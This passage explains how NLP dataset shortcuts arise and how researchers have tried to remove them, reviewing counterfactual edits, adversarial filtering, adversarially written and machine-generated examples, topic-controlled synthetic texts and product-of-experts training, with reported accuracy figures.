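In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to make only the edits needed to reverse the labels of IMDb film reviews. One worker changed one of the "worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to one of the "wildest" and raised a rating from 3 out of 10 to 8. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

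In the two-feature example, this procedure cancels the shortcut exactly. If the shortcut points to the correct label in 95% of the original texts, it points to the wrong one in 95% of the edited versions, because the edit changes the label but not the shortcut. Over both sets it is right half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Something similar happened with the reviews, where simple models trained only on the originals treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism. Editors left these words in place, so the words stopped predicting the label in the combined data.

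The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on 3,400 reviews of each kind.

| Test data | Original reviews only | Half originals, half edited versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb (source) | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Amazon | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp | 85.3% | 89.4% |

BERT lost about two points on the source data and gained four or five on the target data. It also distinguished edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, so it may still have applied the shortcut to some of the originals.

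The method has done worse on language inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 8,300 pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, made up of 1,700 original SNLI pairs and edited versions of them. This model did no better on MNLI than one trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. When the test hypotheses ended with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true", it did worse than one trained on just the 1,700 originals. The edited data are also more repetitive, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if editing a pair takes as long as writing one.

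Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why counterfactual edits can do harm. Words that the editors leave unchanged appear under both labels, so a classifier learns to ignore them. This removes shortcuts, but it also removes real evidence. For example, if a premise mentions two children eating pizza, an editor might change the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" to say that they are drinking. The word "two" then appears under both labels, and a classifier that learns to ignore it fails when another hypothesis mentions three children.

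They tested this by training RoBERTa on one kind of edit at a time. After training on edits that only inserted words, it scored 67.8% on edits that replaced single words, compared with 75.2% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Mixing more kinds of edit, with the total held at 1,400 examples, raised accuracy on MNLI. Training on the full set of edits instead of ordinary pairs raised BERT's MNLI accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. The editors' own habits also affected the data, in which negations were even more closely tied to contradiction than in SNLI.

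The two tasks probably differ because of the length of their texts. Opinion appears in many places in a film review, so an editor has to change several of them, whereas an SNLI hypothesis averages eight words and replacing one word is often enough.

### Throwing out the easy examples

A dataset builder can delete examples that a model can solve with shortcuts, instead of adding new ones. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, an automatic method for doing this, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied it to SNLI in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a tenth of the data and used it to turn each remaining sentence pair into a vector. They split these vectors at random many times, each time training a simple linear classifier on one part and testing it on the rest. A pair's predictability score is the share of its tests in which the classifier got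 its label right. AFLite deletes the pairs with the highest scores and repeats the splitting and scoring on the rest.

For example, the pair "A person is sleeping" and "Nobody is sleeping" would likely be deleted. If 60 of 64 linear classifiers label it a contradiction, its score is 0.94.

Filtering cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the non-entailed HANS cases, where judging by word overlap gives the wrong answer.

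| Heuristic tested | Full SNLI | Random 182,000 pairs | Filtered 182,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

Training on the filtered third of the dataset worked better than training on all of it. On seven other groups of challenge examples, though, the two approaches scored within three points of each other, and training on the full dataset did better on three of the seven.

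The main objection to AFLite is that it deletes examples that are easy because they are clear, as well as those that are easy because they contain a shortcut. It might also raise the share of labelling errors, since a wrong label is hard to predict. However, in a test on artificial data, it removed most of the points whose labels Le Bras and colleagues had deliberately flipped. They also report that RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62% after filtering, and suggest that the original score was inflated. Some of that drop would occur even if the score were not inflated, because the filter used RoBERTa's own features to decide which examples were too easy.

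### Examples written to fool a classifier

Nie and colleagues (2020) built Adversarial NLI by having people write examples meant to fool a trained classifier. A writer who suspects that the classifier relies on word overlap might try the premise "The manager thanked the clerk" with the hypothesis "The clerk thanked the manager". If the classifier answers "entailment", the example is worth keeping. Vidgen and colleagues (2021) did the same for hate speech over four rounds, retraining the classifier between rounds. A harmless post such as "I hate it when people insult immigrants" might fool a classifier that reacts to individual words.

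*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers on three datasets of human-written posts: HateXplain, Davidson and Measuring Hate Speech. A RoBERTa trained on Vidgen and colleagues' data averages an F1 of 73.8. Detoxify, a RoBERTa trained on online comments labelled for toxicity, averages 69.1, but toxicity is a broader category than hate speech, so part of that gap may come from the definitions. A RoBERTa trained on thirteen existing hate-speech datasets averages 77.1, though that average may be inflated because the thirteen probably include some of the test data. On Davidson, this model scores 90.8, seven points higher than the best large language model in the comparison.

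The main weakness of this approach, as Huang and colleagues point out, is that the examples target one model. Writers find that classifier's weaknesses, and a different network may have others. The resulting dataset also over-represents examples that were difficult for that classifier.

### Machine-written examples, checked by people

Language models can write examples faster than people. *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write new inference pairs modelled on the most useful ones in MNLI.

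1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and found the quarter of the pairs on which its confidence in the correct label varied most during training. They grouped each of these pairs with four similar ones that had the same label.
2. They showed each group to GPT-3, which wrote new pairs on the same pattern.
3. They kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions had varied most between training epochs.
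4. Two crowd workers labelled each remaining pair, and could revise or discard it.

In one MNLI pair, each part has a 5 percent chance of being free of defects and therefore a 95 percent chance of having a defect. Given a group of examples that included this pair, GPT-3 wrote the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

WANLI has 107,885 pairs, about a quarter as many as MNLI. Training RoBERTa-large on WANLI instead of MNLI improved its results on all eight out-of-distribution test sets, including gains of 11% on HANS and 9% on Adversarial NLI. The HANS gain can't come from a general bias against predicting "entailment", because entailments are slightly more common in WANLI (37%) than in MNLI (a third).

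People revised only 3.54% of the pairs, so nearly all the wording is GPT-3's. Text written by language models also has recurring patterns. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, measured these patterns by giving three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Given a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool" as the contradiction. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions.

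They then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone:

| Who wrote the hypotheses | Accuracy without the premise |
| --- | --- |
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

GPT-4 seems to exaggerate the crowd workers' writing habits. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses, without the premises, scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 16 points higher than on SNLI's own. The generated datasets had no filtering or human revision, so the result doesn't apply directly to WANLI, which had both. Liu and colleagues found fewer of the known shortcuts in WANLI than in MNLI, but checking for known shortcuts can't rule out new ones.

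### Separating topic from genre

Researchers can also use generated text to target a single shortcut. In *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, Roussinov and Sharoff (2023) trained classifiers to recognise six genres: opinion pieces, instructions, news reports, personal blogs, encyclopedia articles and product reviews. People can recognise a genre whatever the subject, but in a real collection some subjects are more common in each genre. Many of the reviews in this collection, for example, are about books and music, so a classifier can use the subject as a clue to the genre.

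To measure how much this matters, they trained a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on 2.3 million web pages. It produced 25 topics, including sport, health and politics. For each topic, they built an on-topic training set from the texts most strongly related to it and an off-topic set from those least related, both with equal numbers of texts from every genre. They then tested classifiers trained on each set using 300 other on-topic texts per genre. The off-topic set for sport covers many subjects, although the paper describes the problem as training on politics and testing on sport or medicine.

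The comparison isolates the change of topic well. Class proportions are the same everywhere and each text's genre label comes from its source, so a drop can't be due to a shift in class balance or to mismatched label definitions. The table gives RoBERTa-large's F1, averaged over the 25 topics. The last two columns show results with one synthetic text added for every real off-topic text.

| Texts per genre | On-topic | Off-topic | Off-topic plus ordinary synthetic texts | Off-topic plus synthetic texts on the test topic |
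| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 65.1 |
| 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 |

The off-topic classifiers score 16 to 30 points lower. Thirty on-topic texts per genre are worth almost as much as a thousand off-topic ones.

To write the synthetic texts, Roussinov and Sharoff fine-tuned six copies of T5-small, a small text generator, one for each genre. Each copy learned from the off-topic training texts to turn ten keywords back into a full text. The keywords were the words most typical of a text's topics. If *L*(*D*, *t*) measures how strongly document *D* belongs to topic *t*, and *L*(*w*, *t*) how strongly word *w* does, a word that occurs *n* times gets the score

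*n* · Σ_*t* *L*(*D*, *t*) · *L*(*w*, *t*).

They then took lists of keywords from on-topic test texts, without using the genre labels, and gave each list to all six generators. Words about sport now appeared equally often in synthetic news, reviews, blogs and the other genres, so they no longer indicated a particular one.

For instance, a review of the reggae album *Catch a Fire* supplied keywords such as "music", "fire" and "album". The generators turned these into texts including another review, a forum question about a release date, and an encyclopedia entry that begins "He wrote poetry in a Broadway". The texts make little sense, but they imitate the style of each genre, which is enough for the classifier.

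Further tests support this explanation. The gain disappeared when Roussinov and Sharoff shuffled the genre labels of the synthetic texts, and also when they took the keywords from random off-topic texts. Generating three or five times as many synthetic texts made no significant difference.

The average gain of three to six points recovers only an eighth to a quarter of the loss, and it varies widely by topic. With 1,000 texts per genre, the F1 score on sport rose from 65.9 to 79.3, closing nearly half the gap to the on-topic score of 94.3, while the score on health fell from 69.2 to 67.3. In all, scores fell on eight of the 25 topics, including six of the eight where the off-topic classifier already scored above 84, so the synthetic texts helped mainly where transfer was poor. Roussinov and Sharoff suspect that generation fails when a topic occurs almost entirely in one genre, because the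 generators for the other genres then have little to learn from.

The method also needs unlabelled texts on the new topic, and it doesn't address a second shortcut in the data. Each genre comes from a single source, such as Amazon for reviews and StackExchange for instructions, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the website. Roussinov and Sharoff tried to limit this by removing numbers and punctuation and starting each extract at a random point. Even so, RoBERTa's on-topic score of 94.9 is slightly above human raters' 93%. Its score would probably fall further on reviews from another website.

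Changing the topic also affected a much larger model used without fine-tuning. In spring 2023, Roussinov and Sharoff gave ChatGPT five examples of each of two genres and asked it to classify a new text. It was right 83% of the time with on-topic examples and 42% of the time with off-topic ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The test had only 72 cases, and ChatGPT has changed a lot since.

### Synthetic hate speech

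Zhang and colleagues applied the idea of controlled variety to hate speech, where classifiers often learn the shortcut of treating any mention of a frequently attacked group as a sign of hate. Their PersonaHate pipeline uses eight language models to write both favourable and hostile remarks about each of 34 identity groups, in the voices of 2,285 imaginary speakers. A remark is labelled hateful if at least four of six automated judges classify it that way. The final training set has 67,452 texts. Half the texts about each group are hateful, so naming a group no longer predicts the label.

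DeBERTa-v3's average F1 on four test datasets rose from 64.5 to 72.6 when its 2,000 training texts covered 34 groups and eight language models instead of one of each. More variety therefore helps even when the amount of data stays the same. Three of the test datasets contain human-written posts and the fourth, HateBenchSet, contains machine-written ones, so the table shows the two kinds separately.

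| Training data | Average F1, three human-written datasets | F1, machine-written dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vidgen and colleagues' data (RoBERTa) | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| The same, then PersonaHate | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Thirteen existing datasets (RoBERTa) | 77.1 | 82.7 |
| The same, then PersonaHate | 76.3 | 87.1 |
| PersonaHate only (RoBERTa) | 70.4 | 87.1 |
| PersonaHate only (DeBERTa-v3) | 73.7 | 88.9 |

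Zhang and colleagues report that PersonaHate improved both RoBERTa models already trained on hate speech, by 2.1 and 0.5 points on average. All of the improvement comes from the machine-written dataset. On human-written posts, one model stayed the same and the other got slightly worse. PersonaHate is still useful to someone with no human-written training data, since DeBERTa-v3 trained on it alone matches the RoBERTa trained on Vidgen and colleagues' examples.

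### Product-of-experts training

If a developer knows what the shortcut is but can't change the data, the training loss can compensate for it. In product-of-experts training, the developer first trains a weak model that can only learn the shortcut, such as a hypothesis-only classifier. The developer then freezes the weak model and trains the main one on the two models' combined prediction. If *b*(*y*|*x*) is the weak model's probability for label *y* and *p*(*y*|*x*) is the main model's, the combined probability is

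*q*(*y*|*x*) = softmax(log *p*(*y*|*x*) + log *b*(*y*|*x*)),

which amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the products so that they add up to 1. The loss is −log *q* for the correct label. At test time, the developer discards the weak model and uses *p* alone.

Suppose there are two labels, contradiction and entailment. The hypothesis contains "nobody", so the weak model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9. The main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability of contradiction is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. In the table, the "push" is the size of the gradient on the main model's log-odds, or how strongly this example changes that model's prediction.

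| Correct label | Ordinary loss | Ordinary push | Combined loss | Combined push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction (shortcut right) | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Entailment (shortcut wrong) | 0.69 | 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.9 |

The main model learns little from examples that the shortcut already explains and a lot from the exceptions. In ordinary training, both kinds of examples have the same influence.

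The method works perfectly in the two-feature example. A weak model that uses only the shortcut supplies its log-odds of 2.94, so the main model learns only the signal and scores 85% on both corpora.

This depends on a weak model that captures only the shortcut, and at its true strength. If the weak model is overconfident and gives the shortcut's label 99% instead of 95%, it supplies log-odds of 4.60, and the main model learns a weight of −1.65 on the shortcut to compensate. If the weak model also learns part of the real signal, training doesn't push the main model to learn that part. The developer also has to know about the shortcut in advance.

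Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, tried to replicate the method on SNLI with ELECTRA-small, an encoder with 14 million weights. Accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 89.3% for ordinary training, and agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. The hypothesis-only model was right on 45.8% of the examples, so a perfect classifier would agree with it that often. Agreement of 45.00% is about what one would expect from a classifier that doesn't copy its mistakes.

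However, Mathew divided each example's loss by roughly *c*^1.5, where *c* is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label. This is not a product of experts, because it reduces the influence of every example on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, including those it gets confidently wrong, which a product of experts would emphasise. The weights listed in the paper also don't match its formula. An example with *c* = 0.38 should count 3.5 times as much as one with *c* = 0.87, but the listed weights differ by a factor of 8.8.

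Mathew also did not measure transfer to another dataset, such as MNLI or HANS. The closest substitute was a set of specially written tests of negation, paraphrase, word overlap and numbers, with 200 to 500 examples each. Accuracy on these rose by 1.6 to 3.3 points, which is fewer than 20 examples per test, so the replication is not evidence that the method improves out-of-distribution performance.

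### What a dataset builder can do

The easiest precaution is to collect each class from several sources, and to have each source supply every class. A dataset builder can make a table with classes as rows and sources or topics as columns, then look for empty cells. Fomin's collection of malicious prompts had many empty cells. Adding even a few texts to an empty cell may help a lot, as thirty on-topic texts per genre did in Roussinov and Sharoff's experiment.

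The builder should then split the data by source, so that no website, author or template contributes to both the training and test sets. The score on this split should be published beside the score on a random split. Each test source needs to contain every class. If all its texts are harmless, for example, the test can reveal false alarms but not missed attacks.

Partial-input baselines, such as hypothesis-only classifiers, reveal some shortcuts before anyone trains a large model. For other tasks, the partial input could be a text's length, its formatting or the name of its source. A low baseline score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. A hypothesis-only classifier, for example, can't detect word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis.

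None of these steps helps with mismatched label definitions, so the builder also needs to publish the full annotation guidelines, including decisions on borderline cases, and every annotator's answer alongside the final label. In WANLI, for example, when two workers chose different labels for an unrevised pair, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two at random. Someone who defines the labels differently can use the separate answers to find the disputed examples and relabel those first.
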